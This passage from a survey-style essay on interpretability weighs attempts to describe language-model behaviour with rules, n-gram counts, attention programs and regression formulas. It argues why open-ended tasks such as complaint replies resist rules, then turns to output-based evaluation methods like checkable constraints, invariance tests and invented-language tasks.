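In later layers, features need more rules, and the rules fit less well. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's features may be poor units for stating the rules. The rules also become harder to read, because the input features of later layers no longer correspond to single tokens. To understand a rule such as "if feature 8,112 occurs before feature 305", a reader would need an explanation of both features.

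Replacing each feature with its own rules until only tokens remain would solve this, but the number of rules would grow rapidly with each layer. If every feature had 100 rules, each with two conditions, a feature in the second layer would have 100 × 100 × 100, or one million, rules about tokens, and a feature in the third would have 100 trillion. Naming the intermediate features would avoid this expansion, but the rules would then be only as precise as those names.

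Absence rules make the list longer still. To find them, Friedman and colleagues take a feature's best skip-gram rule and look for a distractor, an input feature that attracts more attention than the rule's first token and has a negative value score. They give different figures for how common distractors are. The share of first-layer features with a distractor is over a fourth in the abstract and over a third in the introduction. In the results section, they report that a majority of features have one. This may refer to all layers together, since distractors become more common in later layers, according to the appendix. But the appendix gives no overall percentage and no reason for the two first-layer figures.

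Many of these distractors may rarely matter in practice. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and activations were lower on average in those examples. When the researchers added the distractor word to the start of a text one to four times, the activation fell further with each copy. Any added word takes some attention, so repeating the experiment with a neutral word would show how much of the drop is specific to the distractor.

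### Why a balanced test overstates precision

To test the rules for a feature, Friedman and colleagues use the texts that activate it most strongly as positive examples and random texts where it is inactive as negative ones. According to the main text, they use 100 of each and split them into two equal sets, but according to the appendix, they use 150 of each and split them into three. Either way, the final test uses about 50 positive and 50 negative examples.

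The negative examples are too easy. Each is a random position in a text, and few such positions contain the word "then". The incorrect rule "active at every 'then'" would do very well on the "If ... then" feature, because the test would contain almost no cases like "since then". Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall over precision for this reason. The positive examples also leave out weak activations, which may follow different rules.

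Even with harder negative examples, precision would depend on how common the positive ones are. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ is the share of inactive positions that the rules wrongly pick out, and $p$ is the share of positions where the feature is active, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

As an illustration with invented rates, suppose that a list of rules has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 5%:

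| How often the feature is active | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 positions (balanced test) | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |

In a million tokens of ordinary text, a feature that is active once in 1,000 tokens is active 1,000 times. The rules match 900 of these, but also match almost 50,000 positions where the feature is inactive. Nearly all of their "active" predictions would therefore be wrong, although their precision on the balanced test was 95%.

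Features this rare are not unusual in this research. Friedman and colleagues included any feature that was active in at least 100 of 50,000 sequences of 64 tokens, so a feature could qualify while active on only one token in 32,000.

False positives are also harder to keep rare with long lists. If each of 100 rules wrongly matches one token in 2,000, and they all match different tokens, the list has a false-positive rate of 5%. To reach 90% precision for a feature that is active once in 1,000 tokens, the rate would have to be about one in 10,000. A test with 50 negative examples is too small to confirm a rate that low, because even if the rules made no mistakes, the 95% confidence interval would extend to about 7%. Averaging over many features gives a better estimate of the typical rate, but not of the rate for any particular list.

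The same problem affects tests of verbal descriptions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of pets. In a set with two dogs, a cat and three wild animals, "animal" has perfect recall because it covers all the pets, and "dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates the neuron, but only "pet" has both.

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures by making correct descriptions too narrow or too general and checking whether the scores fell. Measures that used only the strongest activations, or those plus a random sample, failed at least one check. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, passed. Friedman and colleagues also report F1 but calculate it on balanced data. In the illustration above, F1 would be 0.92 on balanced data and 0.03 at the natural frequency.

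A better test would run the rules on every token of some ordinary texts and count all the mistakes. It could also include near misses, such as "then" without an earlier "If".

### Short programs instead of long lists

A program can replace many separate rules if it can express what they have in common. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write a Python function for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four models. Each function takes a sentence and predicts how much attention the head puts from each token on every earlier token. For BERT, which reads in both directions, the functions also predict attention to later tokens. The functions can use grammatical information, so one line of code can cover every verb or every adjective.

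Hayes and colleagues measure the overlap between the real attention weights and those a program predicts. For each pair of tokens, they take the smaller and the larger of the two weights, then divide the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones. With the best available program for each head, the average overlap was 69% for GPT-2 small and 79% for a Llama model with three billion parameters. The appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 small, and they do not explain the difference.

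A program can reach an overlap of this size and still miss the part of a head's behaviour that matters. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, often as a default when no other token is relevant. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention there and 20% on an informative word. A program that always chooses the first token has an overlap of 0.8/1.2, or 67%, but misses the informative word.

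Replacing heads with their programs is a stronger test. When Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of a model's heads, starting with the best matches, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose by as little as 16%. They also report that 30% to 40% of the heads can be replaced without significantly worse results on multiple-choice questions. However, deleting the same heads gave almost the same results on these questions until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 small and about a third in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. For these two models, the question results are therefore weak evidence that the programs describe what the heads contribute.

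The perplexity results are more convincing. Replacing heads with programs worked better than deleting them at every level tested in GPT-2 small and the larger Llama model, but in TinyLlama only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Even a perfect program of this kind would only predict where a head attends. The information the head brings in depends on learned matrices, which the program does not describe.

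Hayes and colleagues found the early layers of GPT-2 small harder to match, whereas Friedman and colleagues had more trouble with later layers. These results need not conflict, because a program can predict that a late head attends to the first token without explaining the features the head produces.

### Rules from counts in the training data

Nguyen's rules predict the next token directly. They use n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ tokens, and each rule looks at up to seven of the most recent tokens. For each of these, the rule keeps the token, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any single token. The rule then finds all the places in the training data that match the resulting pattern and counts what comes next:

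$$R(t) = \frac{\text{number of times the pattern is followed by } t}{\text{number of times the pattern is followed by any token}}.$$

One children's story contains the phrase "Roxy loved to climb". One rule for predicting the last word of this phrase keeps the full stop before the name and the words "loved to", but replaces "Roxy" with a wildcard. In the training stories, the word that most often follows this pattern is "play". The model also predicts "play" rather than "climb".

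Nguyen counts 378 distinct rules for patterns of up to seven tokens. This is probably an error, since the method that gives the paper's 233 rules for up to six tokens would give 610 for seven. Either number is small enough to list, but the rules cannot predict anything without data on how often each pattern occurs in the training text. For TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories with 480 million tokens, that database could have several billion rows, so nobody could apply the method by hand, even though it can be explained on one page.

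For each context, Nguyen selects the rule whose predicted probabilities are closest to the model's. The selected rule and the model gave the highest probability to the same token (top-1 agreement) in 79% of contexts for a 160-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, and in 68% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia.

These figures are surprisingly high, but they depend on choosing the rule after seeing the model's answer. Someone with the rules but not the model would not know which of the several hundred to use. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the rules a description rather than an explanation, because nothing predicts which rule will fit.

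Nguyen also tests backoff, a procedure that does not need access to the model's answer. It always uses the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data.

| Rules allowed | Rule chosen | Agreement on TinyStories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff | Before seeing the model's answer | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Any run of most recent tokens | After | 65.2% | 52.7% |
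| Some tokens dropped | After | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Some tokens dropped or replaced by wildcards | After | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The first two rows use the same kind of rule, so the gain of about nine points comes entirely from choosing the rule after the fact. The remaining gain comes from adding more kinds of rules, but the procedure also chooses among these after the fact. A fair estimate of how well these rules could predict the model in advance is therefore closer to 57% and 44%, unless someone finds a better way to select a rule from the context alone.

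Nguyen points out that a large enough set of rules can match every top prediction trivially, for example by having one rule for each token in the vocabulary that always predicts that token. The paper therefore also reports how much the full probabilities differ. On TinyStories, about 27% of the probability would have to move between tokens, on average, to turn the best rule's prediction into the model's. With backoff the figure is 47%, so the richer rules fit better. It would also help to know how often the closest rule matches the top token when the procedure is given the model's prediction for an unrelated context. Any agreement in that test would come only from having many rules to choose from.

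### What agreement on the top token leaves out

A model may give "play" a probability of 30% and "climb" 28%, while the selected rule gives "play" 90%. The top token is the same, but the rule doesn't reflect that the two words are almost equally likely under the model. The difference matters because chatbots often sample from the probabilities instead of always taking the top token.

If a model and a set of rules agree on 79% of tokens and their disagreements are independent, they will produce the same 20 tokens in a row less than 1% of the time. Real disagreements cluster at words that are harder to predict, so the true figure may be higher. But these words often determine the content of an answer, while the easy ones include those that complete a name or a fixed phrase.

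Outputs alone don't reveal the mechanism that produced them, so a rule can match a model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. An n-gram rule may predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is" because the training data contain that sentence many times, while the model looks up a fact about France in a way that also works when the sentence is worded differently.

Nguyen found that when five models trained on the same data in different orders made similar predictions for a context, an n-gram rule usually fitted those predictions well, even if the context was rare. Rules fit worse when the models disagree, since no single rule can match five different predictions. An evaluator could use agreement between models to choose which contexts are worth describing by rules, but would need to train several models and still would not know which rule applies.

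### A formula with fixed weights

Later work avoids choosing a new rule for every prediction. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, use one formula for all words:

$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w) \approx b_0 + b_1 \log p_1(w) + b_2 \log p_5(w) + b_3\, s(w).$$

Here $p_1$ is how common the word $w$ is, $p_5$ is its probability given up to four preceding words, and $s$ measures how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. Michaelov and colleagues fitted the four weights to 1,418 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They found that the formula worked about equally well on words they had not used for fitting.

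The formula fits best early in training, when the models depend heavily on how common a word is. At that peak, it explains between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. The fit then falls sharply, most of all in the largest models, and levels off with the formula still explaining more than half of the variance in every model. The larger models also start to do better on standard benchmarks after the peak, so the behaviour the formula misses probably includes much of what makes them useful.

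Explaining half the variance still leaves large errors for individual words. Suppose the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3, an invented but plausible figure. The typical error would then be about 2.1, which would put the predicted probability of a word off by a factor of about eight. The formula also predicts only the probability of the word that occurs in the text, and that probability does not determine which word the model ranks first.

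*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models' predictions on a cloze test, in which people fill in a missing word, with scores from five-token sequences in Wikipedia. The correlation fell from 0.57 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. In contrast, agreement with Nguyen's rules stayed at about 79% as models trained on TinyStories grew from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This does not mean that larger models in general are as easy to describe as smaller ones, because the stories are simple and the procedure can choose a different rule for each prediction.

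N-gram counts from training data are of little use when the prompt introduces something new. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes tasks in invented languages whose rules the prompt explains, such as that the verb comes last and that the ending "-qw" marks the past tense. For most of these tasks, counts from none of the eight training corpora gave the highest probability to any part of the correct continuation. A model that answers correctly must therefore be using the prompt's instructions in a way that these counts do not capture. The grammar of such a language fits in a few lines, but describing the model would also require explaining how it turns an unfamiliar grammar into sentences.

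## Why open-ended language tasks resist rules

Suppose a shop's chatbot has to answer a customer whose kettle arrived late and broken. At least five separate difficulties make the chatbot hard to describe by rules. Some come from the task, so they would arise in describing any system that replies well, including a person. Others come from the particular model or from the tools researchers use to study it, and a different model or better tools could remove them.

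### Several good procedures

A chatbot answering a complaint about a damaged kettle might list what went wrong, choose a remedy for each problem and then write the reply. Another might start from the usual form of an apology and fill in the details about the kettle. Both could produce the same good reply. A list can also be sorted in several ways, but they must all give the same result, so an evaluator can compare the output with the one right answer. The complaint has no single right reply or procedure. An evaluator who requires the model to "identify the damage before choosing a remedy" would therefore rule out chatbots that reach good replies in other ways.

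This difficulty comes from the task itself, which doesn't require any particular mechanism. Habibi and colleagues' pass rate depends on there being a required one. The difficulty doesn't prevent researchers from describing the mechanism a particular chatbot uses, just as they described both of the methods that small networks learn for modular addition.

An evaluator could test whether this matters in practice by collecting several chatbots whose replies customers rate equally highly, finding where each one represents the damage, and patching that representation. If the remedy changes in some chatbots but not in others, a chatbot can reply well without following a rule about that representation. A little evidence comes from mathematics, where answers are unique. Lippl and colleagues compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning on competition problems and found that responses to the same question involved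 very similar primitives. But Phi-4-Reasoning is a further-trained version of Phi-4, so the similarity may be weak evidence about unrelated models.

### Words that need the judgement they were meant to replace

A rule for answering complaints might be "if the customer reports damage, apologise politely and offer a relevant remedy". A spare lid is a relevant remedy if only the lid is broken, but a discount on the next order is probably not relevant to a customer who has written that they will never order again. A person can apply the rule only by judging what is polite and relevant, which is the judgement the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

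Conditions that a program can check, such as "contains the word sorry and no insults", don't fully capture what "polite" means. The sentence "We are sorry that you feel the lid is broken" meets both conditions but would annoy most customers. A rule against "sorry that you feel" would exclude this sentence, but not the many other ways to be condescending.

In their commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott connect this difficulty to what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, the idea that "we know more than we can tell". Their example is a driver who picks one of two adjacent parking spaces and can't say why. They also quote the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved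 long ago. It wouldn't help much if chatbots wrote exactly as people do, because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, nobody has a mechanistic account of how people write either.

An evaluator can find which parts of a written rule depend on judgement by giving several people the rule and the same hundred replies, and asking which replies comply. If they agree about which replies contain the word "sorry" but disagree about which are relevant, the rule has not defined relevance. People may also agree about politeness without being able to define it, so the evaluator should also write a program that uses only the stated conditions and check whether its results match theirs.

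As long as human judgement is the standard, the difficulty of writing rules is part of the task. A model's internal version of that judgement could still be simple. If one feature tracked politeness well, one rule could be "if the politeness feature is above 3, the reply needs no second apology". This rule is exact, but the feature is defined by a list of learned numbers, so a reader could not apply the rule to a new reply without running the model.

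### Exceptions that accumulate

The chatbot either offers a refund or doesn't, so this decision should be much easier to describe than the wording of its reply. If a researcher has the chatbot's decisions on 1,000 complaints, a table of them takes 1,000 bits, one per complaint. The rule "offer a refund if the goods arrived damaged" might take only 50 bits, but it has exceptions, such as customers who would rather have a replacement.

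Picking out one complaint among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no choices distinguish 1,024 cases. A rule with $k$ exceptions therefore costs

$$L = 50 + 10k \text{ bits}.$$

| Description | Calculation | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Table of all answers | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 |
| Rule with 20 exceptions | 50 + 200 | 250 |
| Rule with 95 exceptions | 50 + 950 | 1,000 |
| Rule with 100 exceptions | 50 + 1,000 | 1,050 |

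A rule that is right 98% of the time shortens the description to a quarter of its length, but a rule that is right 90% of the time does not shorten it at all.

The break-even point depends on how the researcher writes down the exceptions. Listing them one by one takes more bits than necessary. The researcher could instead number every possible set of 100 exceptions among 1,000 complaints and give only the number of the right set, which takes about 465 bits. The rule and its exceptions then take about 515 bits, and together they stay shorter than the table until there are roughly 370 exceptions. So the decisions still have a pattern that a computer could use to compress them. But a reader would have to decode a number with about 140 digits to find out whether one complaint is an exception, so the plain list is the fairer measure for a description that people can carry out by hand.

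Listing the exceptions becomes less efficient as the number of complaints grows. Picking out one complaint among a million takes 20 bits, so if 10% are exceptions, listing them takes two million bits, twice as many as the table. If only 2% are exceptions, the description takes about 400,000 bits, including 50 for the rule.

Exceptions that share a pattern take fewer bits to describe. If 60 of the 100 exceptions are customers who asked for a replacement, a second 50-bit rule can cover all of them, and the total falls to 50 + 50 + 400 = 500 bits. The number of exceptions therefore depends partly on the terms used to write the rules. A researcher who can't express "asked for a replacement" has to list 60 complaints that seem to have nothing in common.

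To see whether the exceptions run out, a researcher could collect complaints in batches, add rules for every pattern in one batch, and count the new exceptions in the next. If the count falls over successive batches, the description is nearing completion, but if it stays steady, the description will keep growing with the data. Comparing the exceptions with an experienced employee's decisions would help to explain them. An exception that the employee also makes comes from the task. If the chatbot refuses refunds to people who write in capital letters and the employee doesn't, the exception comes from the model. Exceptions that look random may come from a pattern that current tools don't detect.

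People who wrote rules by hand ran into the same problem decades before language models. Douglas (2023) recounts in *Large Language Models* that the symbolic approach to artificial intelligence encoded a designer's understanding of a task in explicit rules, such as a grammar for working out the structure of a sentence. This approach did well at chess, algebra and translating programming languages into machine code. But in everyday situations, rules without exceptions turned out to be very rare, and covering even the likely cases took an enormous number of rules. Cyc, an early system built on hand-written knowledge, has over 25 million assertions.

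Those rules had to do the task, whereas a description only has to predict an existing model, including its mistakes. But rules that fully predicted a good chatbot's replies would also be a program for writing good replies, which symbolic AI researchers could not write by hand. The history of symbolic AI is weaker evidence against rules that predict only the refund, because they would not be such a program.

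### Behaviour that is only lookup

The chatbot may also have learned that one brand of kettle has a two-year guarantee and another a three-year one. Knowing the first fact doesn't help with the second. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied this kind of knowledge in a series of posts called "Fact Finding", using the language model Pythia 2.8B. They found that five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, could reliably match the names of 1,500 athletes to their sports. But they could not explain how the layers did it, and in the fourth post they argue that a full explanation of the usual kind may not exist.

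Their argument concerns pure memorisation, where the examples someone has seen are no help with new ones, apart from showing how common each answer is. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for says little about which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. The team distinguishes microfeatures, which apply to one example or a few closely related ones ("is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share ("has the first name George"). The argument then goes as follows:

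1. To explain a network as a readable circuit, a researcher needs intermediate values that correspond to macrofeatures relevant to the answer.
2. If names had such macrofeatures, they would help with guessing the sport of an unfamiliar athlete, and the task would not be pure memorisation.
3. The intermediate values must therefore be irrelevant to the answer, as first names mostly are, or else arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures.
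4. The only exact way to describe an arbitrary mixture is to list its value for every athlete, which is a lookup table.

A small invented example shows how such mixtures can give the right answer. Suppose that a network has two neurons and answers "basketball" if their sum is above 2.5:

| Athlete | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 3 | 0 | 3 | Basketball |
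| Donovan Mitchell | 0 | 3 | 3 | Basketball |
| Aaron Judge | 1 | 1 | 2 | Baseball |

The sum of the two neurons' values separates the two sports, but neither neuron does so alone, since each has a higher value for Judge than for one of the basketball players. There is no better description of what neuron A stands for than its column in the table, because training only had to find numbers that add up correctly.

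For the real network, writing out a column of 1,500 values for each of the 50,000 neurons would take 75 million numbers, whereas the table of answers has only 1,500 rows. The table is a valid rule-based description of the outputs, but it can't be used to predict anything about an athlete who isn't in it.

This difficulty comes from the task, because the link between a name and a sport is largely arbitrary, and better tools would not change that. Each question has one right answer, so the difficulty does not come from open-endedness. But an open-ended reply can contain many such facts, and a description has to account for each one.

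Few tasks are pure memorisation. The DeepMind team notes that the last part of an athlete's name is enough to guess their sport better than chance, perhaps because names reflect where people come from. They call the mixed case "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compare it to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but speakers have to memorise "children". For a task such as recalling kettles' guarantees, a researcher can measure the mixture by predicting the guarantees of unfamiliar kettles from their brand and price. If the predictions are no better than always choosing the most common guarantee, every guarantee has to be stored in a table. If they are better, the remaining errors show how long the table of exceptions has to be.

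The argument also does not rule out describing how the lookup is organised. Each neuron might contribute a weak guess, with errors unrelated to those of the others, so that adding up thousands of guesses gives the right answer. The team mentions this possibility but says it has no efficient way to search through such hypotheses, and doubts that confirming one would be very useful in practice. It also suggests asking which training texts led the model to give an answer. That could explain where a wrong guarantee came from, though not how the network retrieves it.

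### Premises that nobody states

When a customer writes to a shop about a kettle, "The lid is broken. Again.", a reader infers that they have complained before, that they paid for the kettle and that they want the shop to do something, though the message states none of this. A rule with formal conditions can use only what someone has put into it.

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, measured how much is lost when a model turns ordinary language into formal statements. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer questions either by reasoning in words or by writing a program that a separate solver ran. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, which state every clue the solver needs, the average score rose from 28% in words to 72% with the best programs. On EntailmentBank, a set of questions with supporting sentences in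 ordinary English, the score fell from 82% in words to 27% with programs in Prolog, a language for logical rules.

One EntailmentBank question asks which measurement is best expressed in light-years. Its 25 supporting sentences include the facts that light-years measure distance and that stars are light-years apart. Reasoning in words, GPT-4o answered "the distance between stars". When it used Prolog instead, it translated all 25 sentences and wrote a rule with three conditions for the answer: light-years measure length, light-years measure distance, and the answer is a measure of how far something moves.

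The first two conditions hold for any measurement, so only the third narrows the answers. The facts that satisfy it are "distance moved" and "distance travelled", and the program gives those as its answers. The program also contains the fact about stars, as `located_apart(stars, light_years)`, but the rule never uses it. To use it, the rule would need the premise that two things located apart have a distance between them, which nobody had written down because every reader knows it.

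He and Wang also describe trouble with complicated clauses and with statements about what is possible or necessary. The sentence "If you can replace the lid, I may keep the kettle" has both. The customer has not agreed to keep the kettle, so a rule that records "replacement lid, therefore no refund" would be wrong.

The gap of 54 points on EntailmentBank probably overstates the effect of missing premises, because GPT-4o got no example program for this task. On the easier house puzzles, one well-written example raised its Prolog score from 65% to 97%, so some of the failures on EntailmentBank may come from poor Prolog. Newer models may also write better programs. A fairer test would add the missing premises to the supporting sentences and repeat the translation. If the programs then did as well as reasoning in words, the lack of those premises would have been the obstacle.

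Tasks that look well specified can also resist rules. *Beyond Accuracy* could use simple rules for database queries because each of its requests had an answer in the schema. *Before Blaming the LLM, Diagnose the Workflow* (2026) notes that many benchmarks for such queries rely on the same assumption, and that it can fail for company databases and ambiguous requests. Someone who asks for "our best customers" may mean the ones who spend most or the ones who order most often, and the schema doesn't show which.

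People normally leave premises unstated when they use language, so this difficulty lies in the task. Tools can reduce it. A capable model could probably write out most of the premises behind one complaint, but listing in advance the premises that every future complaint might need is much harder.

### Is the limit one of principle?

Researchers disagree about how far better methods could overcome this. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components and countless weak interactions, and that such systems are hard to reduce to simple mechanisms. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by tracking each molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could condense its behaviour into a paragraph, because then the model itself could probably be far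 smaller. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

The comparison between terabytes and a paragraph is persuasive for a complete description of a model, but less so for one behaviour, because a network's size sets only an upper limit on the length of its description. The network that found the most frequent letter corresponded to a program of 16 million lines, yet three lines predicted nearly all of its answers. Although that network had learned only one simple task, it shows that a large file can contain a small procedure, so the size of the file doesn't settle whether the refund decision has a short description.

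The comparison with the weather also supports a more limited conclusion, that language models may be hard to explain from their neurons and circuits but could still follow short rules about larger patterns. A gas has far too many molecules to follow, yet a short law relates its pressure, volume and temperature. Google DeepMind's team also uses the example of a gas to explain its two kinds of feature. Macrofeatures are like pressure and temperature, and a task that depends only on them can have a simple description even if the underlying system is very complicated. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend looking for regularities at a higher level, so their argument is mainly against building explanations up from neurons and circuits.

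They also point to past failures in the field. A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, took months to find a group of components involved in a single task, and these components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In earlier work on the model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to another kind when researchers tried a different set of texts. These failures are good reasons to doubt new claims to have found the rule a component follows. They are weaker evidence about whether such rules can be found at all, since they come from particular methods and from research up to early 2025.

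Eberle and colleagues argue that few people have looked for algorithms in language models because most effort has gone into making models larger or examining low-level circuits without a clear hypothesis. They want researchers to start with candidate procedures, test them against the model and build up a library of primitives. But they also say that a suitable task must have known strategies to compare with the model, as route finding does. Replying to a complaint has no such set of strategies, so even if their programme succeeded, it would not directly identify the algorithms, if any, that models use for open-ended tasks.

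The search would be harder if a model used what they call amortised inference, which means compressing a routine it often needs into a learned function instead of working through the steps each time. Similarly, an experienced employee may see at once that a complaint calls for a refund, while a trainee would go through a checklist. If the chatbot works this way, the checklist may predict its decisions well without describing how the chatbot reaches them.

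Another possibility is that the procedures are fairly simple but researchers describe them in the wrong units. Sharkey and colleagues list how to divide a network "at its joints" as an open problem, since neurons and attention heads both respond to several unrelated things. Friedman and colleagues suspect the same problem in their long lists of rules, and propose training the input and output features together, with a penalty for long rules. They also warn that a rule about one pair of features may be too simple. For example, the response to "If ... then" might depend on a balance between the two words and the distance between them.

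New units could turn scattered exceptions into one pattern, as "asked for a replacement" did for the refunds, but defining them adds to the length of the description. In GPT-2 small, a feature is a direction given by 768 numbers. At eight bits per number, it takes about 6,000 bits to specify, which is more than it could save in a table of 1,000 yes-or-no answers. It shortens the description only if many rules use it or people already have a word for it. Friedman and colleagues' proposal is easy to test. If rules in the new units were equally precise on ordinary text and shorter, even with the definitions of the units included, then some of the earlier rules' length came from the units they were written in.

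Huang and colleagues suggest a middle view, that a language model may contain short programs for particular jobs even if the whole model has none. Douglas describes a stronger hypothesis, that language models solve problems with rules and algorithms much as symbolic programs do, except that training has found the rules. The small networks Huang and colleagues studied support this only in part, since some yielded short programs and others did not.

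Habibi and colleagues are less hopeful about their own method. They list tasks without clear primitives as one of its three limits and suggest no remedy, saying that their framework suits tests of particular abilities better than an overall evaluation. They do suggest remedies for the other two limits. Control tasks with known mechanisms could help set the thresholds, and further kinds of intervention could check the patching results.

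Failing to find a short rule doesn't prove that none exists, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that reproduces a given set of data, or confirm that there is no short one. This is a standard result in the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures information by the length of such programs. Finding a rule for part of a task would be more informative. In the kettle complaint, the chatbot may have to copy an order number, which an induction head could do, and compare the date of purchase with a two-year guarantee. A researcher could vary only the date in 1,000 versions of the complaint and check whether a single cut-off predicts the refund. If the same cut-off still works when the customer is angry, writes in another style or mentions the date in passing, that decision has a short rule, even though the rest of the reply may not. If the cut-off changes with the customer's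 tone, the comparison of dates isn't separate from the rest of what the chatbot does, and a rule for it would have to include the exceptions.

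## Stating what must hold without stating the procedure

An evaluator can write down conditions that a good chatbot reply must meet, even if nobody can write rules for how the chatbot composes it. The rules for the SQL model placed such conditions on the network's internals, but four common methods need only a model's outputs. These methods use constraints that a program can check, comparisons between the outputs for two versions of an input, tasks in invented languages, and rubrics (lists of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade a text).

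Suppose a heart specialist writes to a patient's family doctor, and a model has to summarise the letter for the patient. According to the letter, she has an irregular heartbeat and is allergic to penicillin. She should stop taking aspirin and start apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, at 5 mg twice a day. She should also have a blood test in two weeks to check her kidneys.

### Constraints that a program can check

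An evaluator could require the summary to:

- have at most 100 words;
- contain "apixaban" and "5 mg";
- contain no abbreviation from a fixed list, such as "AF" or "bd".

These rules have no undefined terms, so a short program can apply them, and two evaluators who run it will get the same results. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests models this way. According to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), it has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint. *SEIF* (2026) gives the examples of writing more than 400 words and using a keyword exactly three times.

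Evaluators still have to decide how to score responses. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) uses a loose version of the IFEval score, which allows small formatting differences. Some researchers report the share of constraints a model meets, while others report the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint. The second share is usually lower because small error rates add up over several constraints, as they did over the names in an SQL query.

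These constraints barely test meaning, which is their main weakness. "Stop apixaban 5 mg and keep taking aspirin" meets all three, although it reverses both of the specialist's instructions. A good summary that writes the dose as "five milligrams" fails. To measure how often the constraints accept summaries with the wrong meaning, an evaluator could take good summaries, reverse one instruction in each, and count how many still pass.

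Constraints also become less informative if developers train models on them. *LIFT* (2026) describes how a later benchmark, IFBench, counters overfitting to IFEval by testing types of constraint that its training set leaves out. A model that does well on familiar types but badly on new ones may have learned those types instead of a general ability to follow instructions. But *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes IFBench as the harder benchmark, so some drop in score would be normal. A fairer test would compare the drop with that of a model that had no training on constraints.

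When an instruction concerns content or style, a program often can't check it. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning* notes that the benchmark FollowBench therefore uses a strong language model as the evaluator. The benchmark can then test more of what matters, but its users have to trust that model's judgement.

### Changing the input and comparing the outputs

An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same in the relevant respect. A sensitivity test changes something that should matter and checks that the output changes accordingly. For the medical letter, an evaluator could require that:

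- adding a paragraph about hospital parking leaves the drugs, doses and dates in the summary unchanged;
- changing 5 mg to 2.5 mg in the letter changes the dose in the summary and no other instruction;
- changing "stop aspirin" to "continue aspirin" reverses that instruction in the summary.

These tests can detect a reversed instruction that a keyword check would miss. The evaluator only needs to know which facts should change and doesn't have to define a good summary.

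Because of sampling, two summaries of the same letter may differ. The evaluator should therefore compare facts such as the dose, and run the model twice on the original letter to get a baseline. If the dose differs in 3% of these repeated runs and in 9% of runs with the parking paragraph added, the paragraph accounts for about six percentage points.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) measured a baseline of this kind for a model that grades medical answers. The grader assessed the same answers under two Japanese versions of a set of criteria. Its verdict changed 7.3% of the time when a criterion had identical text and weight in both versions, and 10.7% of the time when the two versions were different translations with no substantive change. About two thirds of the changes in the second group would therefore probably have happened even with identical wording, but without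 the baseline, someone might have attributed them all to the translation. The estimate is rough because the two groups contained different criteria.

A model can pass such tests and still write bad summaries. If it always leaves out the penicillin allergy, adding the parking paragraph won't reveal the omission. The methods work better together. A sensitivity test can catch a model that always writes "Please ask your doctor", which passes every invariance test, and a word limit can catch one that copies out the whole letter, which passes the sensitivity tests as well.

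The evaluator may also be wrong about what should matter. Doctors consider age when they choose a dose of apixaban, so if the patient's age is changed from 71 to 81, a careful model might add to its summary a suggestion to check the dose with the doctor. A test that treats age as irrelevant would count that as an error. If clinicians read the failed pairs and often approve of the change in the summary, the evaluator should correct the test.

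Like R1 in the SQL experiment, even a sensitivity test that works as intended shows only that the output depends on a fact in the letter, not how the model used that fact.

### Tasks in invented languages

A model might get part of the summary right without using the letter. Doctors often stop aspirin when they start apixaban, so a model could have learned to expect that instruction. An evaluator can rule out this kind of guess by inventing rules for the task that appear only in the prompt.

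*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* does this with fictional languages that the prompt describes without examples. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2-32B, Llama-3-70B, and Qwen3-32B with and without written-out reasoning. The Llama model was a base model, which has not been further trained to follow instructions. Each model answered 50 times per rule, and programs checked particular aspects of the answers.

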